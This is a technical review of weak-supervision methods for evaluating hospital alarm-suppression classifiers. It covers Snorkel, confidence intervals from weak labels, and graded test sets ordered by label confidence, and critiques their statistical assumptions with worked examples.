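The calculation depends on conditional independence, which means that among alarms with the same true label, one function's output must not help predict another's. Versions of a single guideline violate this condition. Any alarm that lasts 70 seconds has also lasted 65 and 60, so whenever the 70-second function is wrong, the other two are wrong as well.

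The resulting errors can be large. Suppose functions 1 and 2 are versions of one guideline, each 70% accurate, and they agree on 98% of alarms. Function 3 comes from an unrelated guideline, is 90% accurate, and agrees with each of the others on 66% of alarms. The same formula gives a₁² = 0.96 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 0.96. The estimated accuracy is then 99% for functions 1 and 2 but only 66% for function 3, which is actually the most accurate.

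Dey and colleagues also assume independence and argue that the model often works well in practice even when the assumption is false, but it did not work well with the Philadelphia functions. In *Automating Weak Label Generation for Data Programming with Clinicians in the Loop*, Park, Pugh and colleagues (2024) applied the 62 functions to the 3,265 low-oxygen alarms. Majority vote labelled 63.0% of the alarms correctly and Snorkel only 46.7%, whereas labelling every alarm suppressible would have been correct for 81%. Dependence between the functions is a likely cause of Snorkel's low accuracy, although Park and colleagues did not isolate its effect.

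### An interval from the confident labels

Pugh and colleagues did not use all the labels to evaluate a classifier. They kept only the alarms that the functions labelled with high confidence. They calculated sensitivity on the confidently suppressible alarms and specificity on the confidently non-suppressible ones, then worked out how far each figure could be from the result of a manual study. The key assumption concerns the classifier's expected rates, meaning its sensitivity or specificity without sampling error:

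| rate on manually labelled alarms − rate on confidently labelled alarms | ≤ 1 − average confidence

If the average confidence is 97%, the classifier's sensitivity on all suppressible alarms differs from its sensitivity on the confident ones by at most three percentage points.

The theorem adds sampling error. Let n be the number of alarms in the confident set, m the number of that class in the manual study, and η the average confidence. The probability that the two measured rates differ by c or more is at most:

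6 · exp( −2nm(c + η − 1)² / (√n + 2√m)² )

Three quantities vary by chance: the classifier's rate in each of the two sets and the average confidence. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, contributes a factor of 2 for each, which makes 6. Setting the whole expression equal to an acceptable failure probability p and solving for c gives the half-width of the interval:

c = (1 − η) + 2√(ln(6/p) / 2n) + √(ln(6/p) / 2m)

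With 1,000 alarms in each set, an average confidence of 0.97 and a failure probability of 5%, each square root is 0.049, so c is 0.03 + 0.098 + 0.049, or about 0.18. If the classifier silences 70% of the confidently suppressible alarms, a manual study should find a sensitivity between 52% and 88%. With 100 alarms in each set, c is about 0.49, which makes the interval too wide to be much use.

Lowering the confidence cut-off adds alarms, which reduces the sampling terms, but it also lowers η. Pugh and colleagues tried many cut-offs and kept the one with the narrowest interval. This weakens the guarantee somewhat, because the theorem assumes a set chosen in advance.

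### How often the intervals held

Pugh and colleagues calculated intervals with a 10% failure probability for a wide range of classifier thresholds and compared them with the curves from the manual labels. They did this for sensitivity, specificity and the trade-off between them on each of the five alarm types, for a total of 15 comparisons. With Snorkel and the correct class balance, the intervals contained the whole curve in all 15 comparisons. They did so in 11 with majority vote, and in 11 with Snorkel and an equal prior. The worst failures were on low-oxygen alarms, where the majority-vote intervals contained 64% of the sensitivity curve and 57% of the specificity curve.

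The perfect result used the exact class balance from the manual labels, which a hospital without labels would not have. Doctors can sometimes supply a good estimate. *High-Confidence Data Programming for Evaluating Suppression of Physiological Alarms*, an earlier paper by Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues on the low-oxygen alarms alone, reports that physicians considered 80% a reasonable figure, almost exactly the true share. But a poor estimate can make the intervals unreliable. For high-heart-rate alarms, where the true share was 3%, assuming a share of 50% gave intervals that contained only 58% of the specificity curve.

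The next table gives the average width of the intervals, from lower to upper limit. The "perfect labels" columns come from applying the same method to the manual labels with a confidence of 99%.

| Alarm | Sensitivity, weak labels | Sensitivity, perfect labels | Specificity, weak labels | Specificity, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.133 |
| Low breathing rate | 0.584 | 0.280 | 0.360 | 0.313 |
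| High breathing rate | 0.568 | 0.347 | 0.239 | 0.209 |
| Low heart rate | 0.715 | 0.654 | 0.760 | 0.485 |
| High heart rate | 0.449 | 0.475 | 0.066 | 0.077 |

For low heart rate, even perfect labels leave very wide intervals, because there are only 79 alarms. The narrow average widths also somewhat understate the uncertainty. For low-oxygen sensitivity with perfect labels, the average width is 0.070, but the formula gives a full width of at least 0.10. The difference probably comes from extreme thresholds. A classifier with an oxygen threshold of 30% silences practically every alarm, so its sensitivity is close to 1 and the upper half of the interval lies outside the possible range. Such thresholds also make the intervals look more reliable, because almost any set of alarms would give the right answer at those thresholds.

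The method did well at choosing a threshold, which is closer to what a hospital needs. Pugh and colleagues looked for the threshold that silences the most alarms while keeping specificity at 90%. The weak and manual labels gave thresholds within one unit of each other for four of the five alarm types. The exception was low heart rate, where the weak labels gave 114 beats per minute and the manual labels gave 103. In the earlier paper, the low-oxygen threshold chosen this way would silence at most 6% of false alarms according to the weak labels and 3% according to the manual ones. With either figure, a hospital would have enough reason not to pay for a full study of that classifier.

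### Confident labels and easy alarms

The assumption behind the intervals can fail even if every confident label is correct, because the functions tend to agree on the alarms that are easiest to judge. Suppose a ward has 1,000 suppressible alarms, of which 600 are easy and 400 are hard. A classifier silences 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, so its true sensitivity is 77%. If the confident set contains only easy alarms, the estimate is 95%. That is 18 percentage points too high, but the assumption allows a gap of only three points when the average confidence is 97%.

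With a failure probability of 5%, the interval in this example is 95% plus or minus 21 points, which contains the true value. With ten times as many alarms, it shrinks to plus or minus 9 points and no longer does. A wide interval can therefore contain the true value even when the assumption is false, and collecting more data reveals the error. So in the small datasets, the Philadelphia result is weak evidence for the assumption. The low-oxygen alarms are a better test because there are many of them and the informed intervals contained the true accuracy, but they come from one ward.

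The confidence figures are also too high. In their earlier paper, Pugh and colleagues checked them against the manual labels for low-oxygen alarms. Confident "suppressible" labels were correct about 10 percentage points less often than their confidence implied, and the confidence of non-suppressible labels was significantly too high at every cut-off. The 2022 formula allows for sampling error in the average confidence but does not correct this bias. If labels with an average confidence of 97% are right only 87% of the time, the first term of the formula should arguably be 0.13 instead of 0.03, which widens the interval from ±0.18 to ±0.28. In 2023, when they used weak labels to build graded test sets, Pugh and colleagues acknowledged that the confidences may not reflect true accuracy.

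The intervals held in Park and colleagues' test even though Snorkel mislabelled many low-oxygen alarms. This was possible because the assumption requires only that the classifier behaves similarly on the two sets of alarms, which can happen even if many labels are wrong. The test was also easier than the situation the method is meant for, because the manual labels were for the same alarms, whereas a real follow-up study would have new patients.

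The sample sizes are also a problem because Pugh and colleagues counted every reading taken during an alarm as a separate case. The theorem assumes these readings are independent, but readings from one alarm share a label and are usually similar. Counting the 3,265 low-oxygen alarms instead of their 11,300 readings would make the sampling terms about 1.9 times as large, and even alarms from the same child are not independent.

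*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) avoids the assumption about easy and hard alarms by calculating the best and worst performance consistent with the weak labels. Suppose the functions give the same pattern of outputs for 100 alarms, Snorkel estimates that 90 of them are suppressible, and the classifier silences 80. At best, all 80 are suppressible and the classifier correctly leaves the 10 non-suppressible alarms alone, so it is right about 90. At worst, it silences all 10 non-suppressible alarms and is right only about the 70 suppressible ones it silences. Without further assumptions, the data cannot narrow the accuracy range of 70% to 90%.

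The method then combines these ranges across all the patterns, so it includes the hard alarms too. If Snorkel had put the chance at 50%, the range would have been 30% to 70%, which is wide because the functions provide little information about such alarms. But the method still needs accurate probabilities for each pattern, so the overconfidence in Philadelphia would make its ranges misleading too.

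### Better rules in Pittsburgh

Dey and colleagues had more success with the simpler question of whether a vital-sign alert from an intensive-care or step-down unit was real or an artefact, such as one caused by movement or a loose sensor. Experienced clinicians had already agreed on rules for recognising artefacts by eye. The team turned these rules into eight labelling functions for breathing-rate alerts and 11 for oxygen alerts. One function recalculates the breathing rate from the chest waveform and labels the alert real if the result is within 15% of the monitor's figure, and an artefact otherwise.

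Dey and colleagues used the weak labels to train random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared their predictions with manual labels for patients excluded from training. The test data were 216 breathing-rate events and 207 oxygen events, each split into three one-minute alerts.

| Method | Breathing: accuracy | Breathing: AUROC | Oxygen: accuracy | Oxygen: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
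| Snorkel labels alone | 0.894 | 0.936 | 0.844 | 0.902 |
| Forest trained on Snorkel labels | 0.915 | 0.951 | 0.881 | 0.940 |
| Forest trained on majority vote | 0.855 | 0.952 | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| Forest trained on manual labels | 0.886 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.964 |

Calling every alert real would be right for 74% of the breathing alerts and 70% of the oxygen alerts, so the weak labels are informative. This is probably because the functions could check the monitor's figure against the underlying waveform, which had at least 62 samples per second, compared with at most one every five seconds in Philadelphia. Snorkel's accuracy estimates added little in Pittsburgh, since forests trained on majority vote had equal or slightly higher AUROCs. Several of the functions analyse the same waveform by different methods, so they are unlikely to be independent.

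These results support weak labels for training more than for testing. A model can learn a good pattern from labels with scattered errors, and the forest trained on Snorkel's labels was more accurate than the labels themselves. But in a test set, every wrong label counts for or against the model. Dey and colleagues still needed manual labels to measure how well their forests worked.

### Asking clinicians for a few labels

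Doctors often find it easier to judge an alarm than to write a rule for judging alarms. They may call a trace "jagged", for example, which is hard to turn into code. Park and colleagues therefore asked for labels instead of rules. Their program selects a small set of representative alarms, a clinician labels them, and every other alarm takes the label of the representative it most resembles. The program measures resemblance with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis so that similar shapes match even if they unfold at different speeds. Repeating the selection from different random starting points produces several complete sets of labels. Each set serves as one labelling function, and majority vote or Snorkel combines them.

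On the low-oxygen alarms, 54 clinician labels gave an accuracy of 80.7% with majority vote and 74.6% with Snorkel. This was far better than with the 62 functions, but no better than the 81% from labelling every alarm suppressible. The F1-score was also lower than that rule would give (0.872 against about 0.895). With 134 clinician labels, majority vote hardly changed and Snorkel fell to 64.2%. Park and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the two classes, so it is unclear how well the labels identify the alarms that should sound.

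They estimate that labelling 134 alarms would take about two hours, compared with roughly 55 hours for the full set. The estimate uses the 54 seconds per alarm from the video study, so it excludes filming and the physician's second review.

A hospital that can obtain 134 correct labels could also use them to test the classifier directly. A random sample of that size would include about 25 non-suppressible low-oxygen alarms. If 90% of them still sounded, an ordinary 90% interval for specificity would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 14 for the weak-label intervals. This comparison is rough because the weak-label figure is an average over many thresholds and also allows for sampling error in a future study. But the random sample needs no prior or labelling function, and it would include hard alarms in their true proportion.

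## Hospital alarms: building a series of harder test sets from weak labels

Intervals built only from confident labels leave out many of the alarms that are hardest to judge. Pugh and colleagues focus on those alarms in their 2023 paper (final version 2024). They treat an uncertain weak label as a sign that the case is hard, which lets them sort unlabelled recordings by difficulty. They then build ten test sets, called "adversarially ordered datasets", each meant to contain more hard cases, and harder ones, than the one before. A developer needs only stored recordings and some labelling functions, so the sets can provide an early check before anyone pays for a study with manual labels.

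### Why an uncertain label may mean a hard case

If two rules written with paediatricians give an alarm opposite labels, the alarm probably has features of both classes, and a classifier may misclassify it for the same reason. The ranking also does not depend on the errors of any particular classifier. ImageNet-A was biased against ResNet-50 because its photographs were selected using that network's errors. Weak labels avoid this bias unless the tested model uses the same rules.

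Pugh and colleagues describe their method as adversarial filtration that uses label confidence as the filter. They suggest that the usual form may not suit medical time series because it removes cases that a model can solve with misleading cues, and they say these data generally lack such cues. But the kidney-injury networks relied on the timing of blood tests, which suggests that these data do contain them. A better reason to avoid the usual form is that it needs correct labels to identify a model's errors, and the hospital has none.

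A label can also be uncertain because the rules cover the case badly. A doctor might recognise a loose sensor at once, but the label will be uncertain if nobody wrote a rule for that pattern. The paper mentions two other ways to find hard cases, which are to measure how much several people disagree when labelling each case and to look for recordings with unusual measurements.

Using human disagreement to select hard alarms would have found very few in the Philadelphia data. The two reviewers who watched the video disagreed about the validity of only about six of 883 alarms. Most alarms that are hard for the rules to label are therefore probably not ambiguous to a person at the bedside. They are hard for a program that, like the classifier under test, sees only the monitor's data.

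### Removing near-copies of a rule

The 62 Philadelphia functions come from only 12 guidelines, and several versions of one guideline can mislead Snorkel. The method therefore begins by pruning the functions:

1. Run every function on every recording and calculate the correlation between each pair of functions' outputs.
2. Draw a graph with one point per function, and link two functions if their correlation is above 0.5.
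3. Find the maximal cliques. A clique is a group in which every function is linked to every other, and it is maximal if no further function could join it.
4. Rank the functions by the number of maximal cliques they belong to. If two are tied, put the one that abstains less often first.
5. Go down the ranking. Keep each function that is still present and delete every other function that shares a clique with it.

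Any two linked functions share a clique, so no linked pair remains. In step 2, the paper's text uses the absolute value of the correlation but its pseudocode uses the correlation itself, so the two versions differ for functions with strongly negative correlations.

In an example with five functions, three label an alarm non-suppressible if it lasts at least 60, 65 or 70 seconds, respectively, and are all linked to one another. The fourth uses how far oxygen falls and is linked only to the 70-second function. The fifth compares the heart rates from two sensors and has no links.

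| Function | Maximal cliques it belongs to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 seconds | 2 | Kept |
| 60 seconds | 1 | Deleted |
| 65 seconds | 1 | Deleted |
| Fall in oxygen | 1 | Deleted |
| Two heart rates | 1 | Kept |

The procedure keeps the 70-second function because it belongs to the most cliques, and removes every function linked to it, so two functions remain. Deleting the 70-second function instead would have left three unlinked functions: the 60-second rule, the fall in oxygen and the comparison of heart rates.

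The procedure works as intended, since Pugh and colleagues aim for the smallest set that covers every clique. But that aim conflicts with the rest of their method, which requires at least three independent functions and later gives higher scores to alarms with more votes. They do not report how many of the 62 functions they kept.

Correlation is also an imperfect test of dependence. Snorkel requires only that the functions' errors be independent, but the outputs of two accurate functions will be correlated even then, because both tend to match the truth. If the two classes are equally common and neither function abstains, the correlation is (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1), where α₁ and α₂ are the functions' accuracies. For two functions that are each 90% accurate, this is 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the pruning would delete one of them. Under these conditions, the same happens to any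 pair of functions that are both more than about 85% accurate. Functions that usually abstain tend to have lower correlations, so they are less likely to be deleted.

### Turning votes into a confidence

The method next combines the remaining functions' outputs into a probabilistic label, which is a label with a confidence attached. A function that does not abstain casts a vote. For each alarm, the method adds up the weights of the functions that voted for each label. If W₁ is the total for the winning label and W₂ the total for the other, then:

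confidence = exp(W₁) / (exp(W₁) + exp(W₂))

This formula is called a softmax. A majority vote gives every function a weight of 1, while Snorkel estimates the weights. Pugh and colleagues set Snorkel to treat the two classes as equally common, since a hospital without labels would not know the real balance. This choice is realistic, but it was the less reliable one in their 2022 study.

With weights of 1, the confidence depends only on the winning margin. A vote of 3 to 0 gives odds of e³ to 1, or 95% confidence. A vote of 6 to 4 gives odds of e² to 1, or 88%, the same as a vote of 2 to 0. Each vote for a class multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.72, which would be correct if the classes were equally common and the functions were independent and each 73% accurate. The 2022 study instead used the vote share as the confidence, so a vote of 6 to 4 would have given 60%.

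### A lower bound that rises with the number of votes

Majority vote and Snorkel both usually give confidences that are too high. Pugh and colleagues also argue that a label based on a few heavily weighted functions deserves less trust than one based on many moderately weighted ones. They therefore replace each confidence with the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to estimate a probability from the number of successes in repeated trials.

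Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses. The 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the probability of heads at which this result would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is the cube root of 0.025, or 0.29. For ten heads in ten tosses, the bound is the tenth root of 0.025, or 0.69. Both runs are all heads, but the bound is higher for the longer run because it is stronger evidence that the coin favors heads.

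For alarms, each vote is a toss, and a correct vote is a success. Nobody knows which votes are correct, so the method substitutes an estimate:

n = number of functions that did not abstain

s = n × confidence

lower bound = B(0.025; s, n − s + 1)

B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The formula works even if s is not a whole number. For a vote of 3 to 0, the softmax confidence is 0.953, so s is 2.86 and the bound is 0.26.

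Pugh and colleagues give no worked example, so the figures in the next table come from applying the formula to four hypothetical votes. The first pair of columns uses the share of votes as the confidence, and the second pair uses the paper's softmax with weights of 1.

| Vote | Share of votes | Lower bound | Softmax confidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
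| 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.998 | 0.69 |
| 10 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Under either version, an alarm on which the functions disagree can rank as easier than one on which they all agree. With shares of votes, 8 to 2 ranks as easier than 3 to 0. With the softmax, 6 to 4 also ranks as easier than 3 to 0, with a bound about twice as high, and so does 5 to 4, with a bound of 0.36. The softmax also makes 8 to 2 almost indistinguishable from 10 to 0.

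### Which alarms count as hard

The number of votes therefore strongly affects which alarms count as hard. An alarm with few votes gets a low bound even if those votes all agree. With one vote, the bound cannot exceed 0.025, however accurate the function is. The maximum is 0.16 with two votes and 0.48 with five.

This can put obvious cases among the hardest. One of the Philadelphia functions labels an alarm non-suppressible if the heart rate stays above 220 for more than ten seconds after the alarm starts. That alone would be enough for a doctor to decide that the alarm should sound. But if every other function abstained, the alarm would have a bound of at most 0.025 and come near the end of the ranking.

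Contradictory votes can also make an alarm look easier. If a vote of 2 to 0 gains one vote on each side, the margin is still two, so the softmax confidence stays at 88%, but the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.29. Three more votes on each side make it 6 to 4 and raise the bound to 0.53, although the winning label is no more likely and the functions now disagree much more.

Counting votes is reasonable because three functions might all be poor or share a fault that pruning missed, whereas ten that agree are less likely to all be wrong. This justifies ranking 10 to 0 above 3 to 0, but not 6 to 4 above 3 to 0, because the four opposing votes are evidence that the label is wrong. If the functions are independent and equally accurate, and the classes are equally common, only the margin matters, so 3 to 0 is a safer label than 6 to 4.

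The ranking needs the probability that the combined label is correct, but the Clopper-Pearson interval estimates the probability that a single vote is correct. If ten independent functions are each 70% accurate and vote 7 to 3, the winning label is about 97% likely to be right when the classes are equally common, but the share of correct votes is still only 70%. The softmax confidence already estimates the probability that the combined label is correct, yet the method treats it as a share of correct votes.

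The interval also loses its 95% guarantee, which holds when real successes are counted in independent trials with the same probability. Here the number of successes is calculated from the confidence that the interval is supposed to correct, and the functions differ in accuracy. If the confidence is badly wrong, the interval can be too. The bound is therefore best treated as a score for sorting alarms, not as a probability.

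In *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) do not assume that the labelling functions are independent. They consider every set of label probabilities that fits the functions' known behaviour, such as how often they disagree and roughly how often each is wrong. For any group of cases, they then find the lowest and highest average probability that a label could have, given this behaviour.

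Suppose one function labels 1,000 alarms and gets 80 to 120 of them wrong. Of any 200 alarms that it labels suppressible, between 40% and 100% are actually suppressible. The share is 40% if the function makes 120 errors and all of them are in this group, and 100% if none are. For a single alarm, the probability of being suppressible could be anything from 0 to 1, since that alarm could be one of the errors.

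More functions narrow the range for large groups, but a single alarm is still too small a group to say much about. This suggests that the bounds for individual alarms in the graded test sets are more precise than the evidence supports. A tester could instead group alarms with the same pattern of votes and rank the groups by their lower limits. This would require some correct labels, because Álvarez and colleagues used 100 labelled cases to estimate how often each function was wrong. In their main test, on images of animals, the intervals they based on standard errors always contained the true share.

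### Ten nested sets

Once every alarm has a lower bound, the method sorts the alarms from the highest bound to the lowest. The first test set contains the top 10%, the second contains the top 20%, and so on until the tenth contains every alarm.

Each test set includes all the easier alarms from the sets before it, which dilutes the hard cases. Suppose the weak labels are right for 98% of alarms in the easiest tenth, and for 97, 96, 94, 92, 89, 85, 80, 72 and 60% in the following tenths. In the tenth set, which contains all the alarms, 86.3% of the labels are still correct. A model that failed on every alarm in the hardest tenth could still score well on this full set. Measuring how a model does on the hardest alarms requires scoring each added tenth separately.

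The sorting is also coarser than ten sets might suggest. With weights of 1, the bound depends only on how many functions voted each way. If five functions remain after pruning, there are only 12 possible patterns, including the one where every function abstains. The 3,265 low-oxygen alarms would share at most 12 different bounds, and the boundary between two sets could fall among hundreds of tied alarms. The paper gives no rule for breaking ties. Snorkel's unequal weights would produce more distinct values, but still only a small number if few functions remained.

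Small datasets also make scores imprecise. There are only 79 low-heart-rate alarms, so the first test set has about eight, and one alarm can change a model's score on it by more than 12 percentage points.

### Judging a model by its falling agreement

A tester runs the model on all ten sets and measures how often it agrees with the weak labels in each. Unusually, a robust model is expected to agree less and less across the series.

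Pugh and colleagues reason that weak labels are often wrong for hard cases, so a good model will disagree with them there. A perfect model would agree with a weak label exactly when that label is correct, so its agreement rate would equal the labels' accuracy, which in the example above falls from 98% in the first set to 86.3% in the tenth. A model that had merely learned to copy the labelling functions would agree 100% of the time in every set. Ordinary scoring against the weak labels would rank the copy above the perfect model, but the lack of any decline in the copy's agreement would show that it repeats the labels' mistakes.

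The rule uses the trend because the level of agreement is hard to interpret. A model that agrees with 86% of the weak labels in the full set may be correct about every alarm or wrong about many, and the tester cannot tell which without the true labels.

Pugh and colleagues measure the trend with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

N is the number of sets, here ten. For each set, d is the difference between its position in the series and its rank by agreement, where rank 1 is the lowest agreement. If agreement falls at every step, ρ is −1. If only one neighbouring pair is out of order, ρ is −0.988. The formula printed in the paper omits "1 −" and so cannot give a negative value, but many of the reported coefficients are negative, so the calculations evidently used the standard formula.

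A model meets the rule if ρ is negative and statistically significant at the 5% level, which for ten sets requires a value below about −0.63. Agreement does not have to fall at every step. Because the test uses only ranks, it ignores the size of the fall. A model whose agreement drops by a tenth of a percentage point at each step gets the same ρ of −1 as one whose agreement drops by five points.

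The argument depends on the weak labels becoming less accurate from set to set. A perfect model's agreement with the labels rises and falls with their accuracy, so if that accuracy stayed level, the rule would reject the perfect model. Pugh and colleagues therefore require a significant downward trend in the labels' accuracy and warn against using any series that lacks one. Checking for this trend takes true labels, which the method was designed to do without, and they leave finding a check that doesn't need them to future work.

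If that problem could be solved, the method would be useful for some of the shifts hospitals care about. The paper suggests building the sets from unlabelled patients whose demographics differ from those in the training data, to check whether a model is biased. It also suggests using the sets to reject weak products early, while keeping clinical trials as the final test of safety.

The paper examines how the sets are ordered but does not apply the rule to a classifier. Pugh's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Weakly-Supervised Evaluation of Medical AI Systems*, tests the rule on artificial alarm-suppression systems designed to differ in accuracy, using the same five types of alarm.

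## Whether the graded test sets measure robustness

The graded test sets measure robustness only if the weak labels become less accurate from the first set to the tenth and a model's falling agreement with them is a sign that the model is robust. Pugh and colleagues tested the first condition on data with known labels and got mixed results. The second condition fails in simple examples even when the first holds.

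### Results on nine collections of data

An appendix to the paper's preprint, *Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023), lists every result. The team built ten sets from each of nine data collections, once with majority vote and once with Snorkel, making 18 runs. Five collections are the Philadelphia alarms. The sixth contains medical images, which the labelling functions classify by searching the accompanying written reports. The last three are book recommendations, spam comments and tweets about the weather.

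The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between a set's position in the series and the accuracy of its weak labels. The correlation is −1 if accuracy falls at every step. Trends marked "n.s." are not significant at the 5% level.

| Collection | Labelled cases | Majority vote | Snorkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-heart-rate alarms | 79 | −0.730 | 0.595 (n.s.) |
| High-heart-rate alarms | 1,315 | −1.000 | −0.806 |
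| Low-breathing-rate alarms | 312 | −0.891 | −0.806 |
| High-breathing-rate alarms | 574 | −0.952 | −0.455 (n.s.) |
| Low-oxygen alarms | 3,265 | 0.188 (n.s.) | −0.612 (n.s.) |
| Medical images | 754 | −0.782 | −0.806 |
| Weather tweets | 100 | −0.976 | −0.976 |
| Book recommendations | 50,530 | −0.321 (n.s.) | −0.539 (n.s.) |
| Spam comments | 250 | −0.767 | −0.656 |

Accuracy fell significantly in 12 of the 18 runs and never rose significantly. On the alarms, it fell significantly in four of the five runs with majority vote but only two of the five with Snorkel. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that majority vote labelled the low-oxygen alarms more accurately than Snorkel did.

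The low-oxygen alarms and the book recommendations are the two largest collections and the only ones without a significant fall in either run. These results give little support to Pugh and colleagues' recommendation to add more unlabelled examples to improve the ordering. Size may not have caused the failures, since the collections differ in other ways too. The book recommendations, for example, have only five labelling functions, the fewest of the nine collections. But low-oxygen alarms are the type a hospital would most want to test, because they were the most common of the five alarm types and the most often suppressible.

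### Why the paper puts avoiding rises first

For comparison, Pugh and colleagues sorted the same data in three simpler ways, leaving out the pruning of near-copies, the lower bound on each label's confidence, or both.

| Ordering | Significant falls | No significant trend | Significant rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, all functions | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence, pruned functions | 14 | 2 | 2 |
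| Lower bound, all functions | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Lower bound, pruned functions (full method) | 12 | 6 | 0 |

The paper states that every simpler ordering produced at least as many significant falls as the full method, but the lower bound without pruning produced one fewer. On the alarms alone, each of the four orderings produced six significant falls. The case for the full method therefore depends on the last column. Pugh and colleagues argue that a method is unattractive if it produces a rise in any application.

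Their reason is that the test reverses if the labels become more accurate along the series. A perfect model's agreement with the labels follows their accuracy, so it would rise too, and the rule would reject the model. A model that deteriorates fast enough along the same series can show falling agreement and pass. A tester without true labels would have no warning that the series was reversed.

This is a good reason to avoid rises, but the rule also rejects a perfect model on a flat series. Pugh and colleagues could identify the six flat series only because they had the true labels. A hospital with unlabelled alarms would not know whether its series was flat, or whether to use majority vote or Snorkel.

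The difference between zero rises and two also comes mostly from one type of alarm. Five of the six rises occurred on high-heart-rate alarms, only 3% of which were suppressible. Of the 62 labelling functions, 40 can give only one label, "suppressible". To be right half the time on high-heart-rate alarms, such a function would have to be at least 32 times as likely to apply that label to a suppressible alarm as to any other (97/3). Many of the 40 probably fall short of this. Because the method assumes that every function is right at least half the time, several near-copies of one that falls short would give a wrong label high confidence and put the alarm among the "easy" ones.

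The majority-vote results support this explanation. Pruning alone changed the coefficient for high-heart-rate alarms from 0.818 to −0.976. With Snorkel, pruning alone left it at 0.927, and it became negative only when Pugh and colleagues added the lower bound.

Elsewhere the lower bound usually sorted the pruned functions' labels worse than plain confidence did. It weakened or reversed the downward trend in 12 of the 18 runs, including all eight outside the alarms. The clearest case is the largest collection, the book recommendations. Plain confidence put them in almost perfect order (−1.000 with majority vote and −0.988 with Snorkel), but the lower bound weakened these coefficients to −0.321 and −0.539. This is probably because the bound depends heavily on the number of votes.

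The full method also showed a nearly significant rise for low-heart-rate alarms with Snorkel, with a coefficient of 0.595 (p = 0.070). There are only 79 of these alarms, so a few different labels might have brought the p-value below 0.05.

### Ten overlapping sets

The p-values are too small because their calculation assumes that the ten accuracies are independent. The test sets are nested, so neighbouring sets have similar accuracies however the alarms are ordered.

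If the ordering had nothing to do with difficulty, labels would be equally accurate in every tenth of the alarms. Ten independent accuracies would then fall at every step about once in 3.6 million attempts (1/10!). In nested sets, each new tenth is about as likely to lower the running accuracy as to raise it, regardless of the earlier steps, so nine falls in a row happen about once in 512 attempts (1/2⁹), or about 7,000 times as often. Weaker trends also reach the significance threshold by chance more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

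A coefficient of −1.000, such as the one for high-heart-rate alarms with majority vote, is still good evidence of a real trend. The −0.656 for spam comments is not good evidence, because its p-value was already 0.039. The error also affects rises, so some of the rises in the simpler orderings could be due to chance, though the repeated rises on high-heart-rate alarms probably are not.

A shuffling test would give better p-values. The tester marks each weak label as right or wrong, shuffles the marks among the alarms, rebuilds the ten sets and recalculates the coefficient. The tester repeats this several thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a trend at least as strong as the real one. Pugh and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could run this test. The test would still need an adjustment for children who contributed many similar alarms.

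Even a correct p-value would not establish that each tenth is harder than the one before. The running accuracy falls whenever a new tenth has less accurate labels than the average of the earlier ones. Suppose the labels are right for 98% of alarms in the first tenth, 70% in the second and 80% in each of the other eight. The running accuracy would then fall at every step, from 98% to 80.8%, even though the labels are more accurate in the third tenth than in the second.

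| Set | Accuracy in the added tenth | Accuracy in the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 70% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 80% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 80% | 80.8% |

Accuracy falls at every step, so the coefficient is a perfect −1. But the hardest alarms are in the second tenth, and the last eight tenths do not differ in difficulty. A developer who studied the last tenth to find a model's worst failures would therefore miss them.

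The last set adds very little because it contains every alarm, so its accuracy is the same for any ordering of the same labels. The first sets do depend on the ordering, but they are the smallest. The first set of weather tweets has ten tweets, and if nine of their labels are right, the 90% interval that Pugh and colleagues use is about plus or minus 16 percentage points.

### How a failing model can pass

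Suppose now that the labels really do become less accurate, as the method requires. Falling agreement is still ambiguous, because agreement depends on the accuracy of both the labels and the model. With two classes, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the accuracy of the labels, m is the accuracy of the model, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

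Swapping a and m leaves the result unchanged, so agreement alone cannot show which of them has deteriorated.

| Alarms | Labels right | Model right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Hard, only the labels deteriorate | 70% | 95% | 68% |
| Hard, only the model deteriorates | 95% | 70% | 68% |
| Hard, both deteriorate | 80% | 80% | 68% |

Requiring the labels to deteriorate excludes the third row but doesn't solve the problem. If the labels are right for 70% of the hard alarms and the model's accuracy also drops to 70%, agreement between them falls to 58%. Agreement then falls more steeply for the failing model than for the sound one, and the failing model passes at least as easily.

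A model that is equally poor on easy and hard alarms also passes. If it is right for 60% of each, its agreement with the labels falls from 59% to 54% as the labels' accuracy drops from 95% to 70%. Agreement also falls for any other model with a constant accuracy above 50% and errors that are independent of the labels' errors. The Spearman coefficient ignores the size of the fall, so a model that is right 60% of the time can get the same −1 as one that is right 95% of the time.

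The rule rejects some models, such as one that copies the labelling functions. This could help check a model trained on weak labels. A model that does worse than chance also fails, because its agreement rises as the labels get worse. Neither result measures how well a model handles hard cases.

A tester who knew how accurate the labels were in each group of alarms could calculate the model's accuracy from the level of agreement:

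m = (agreement + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

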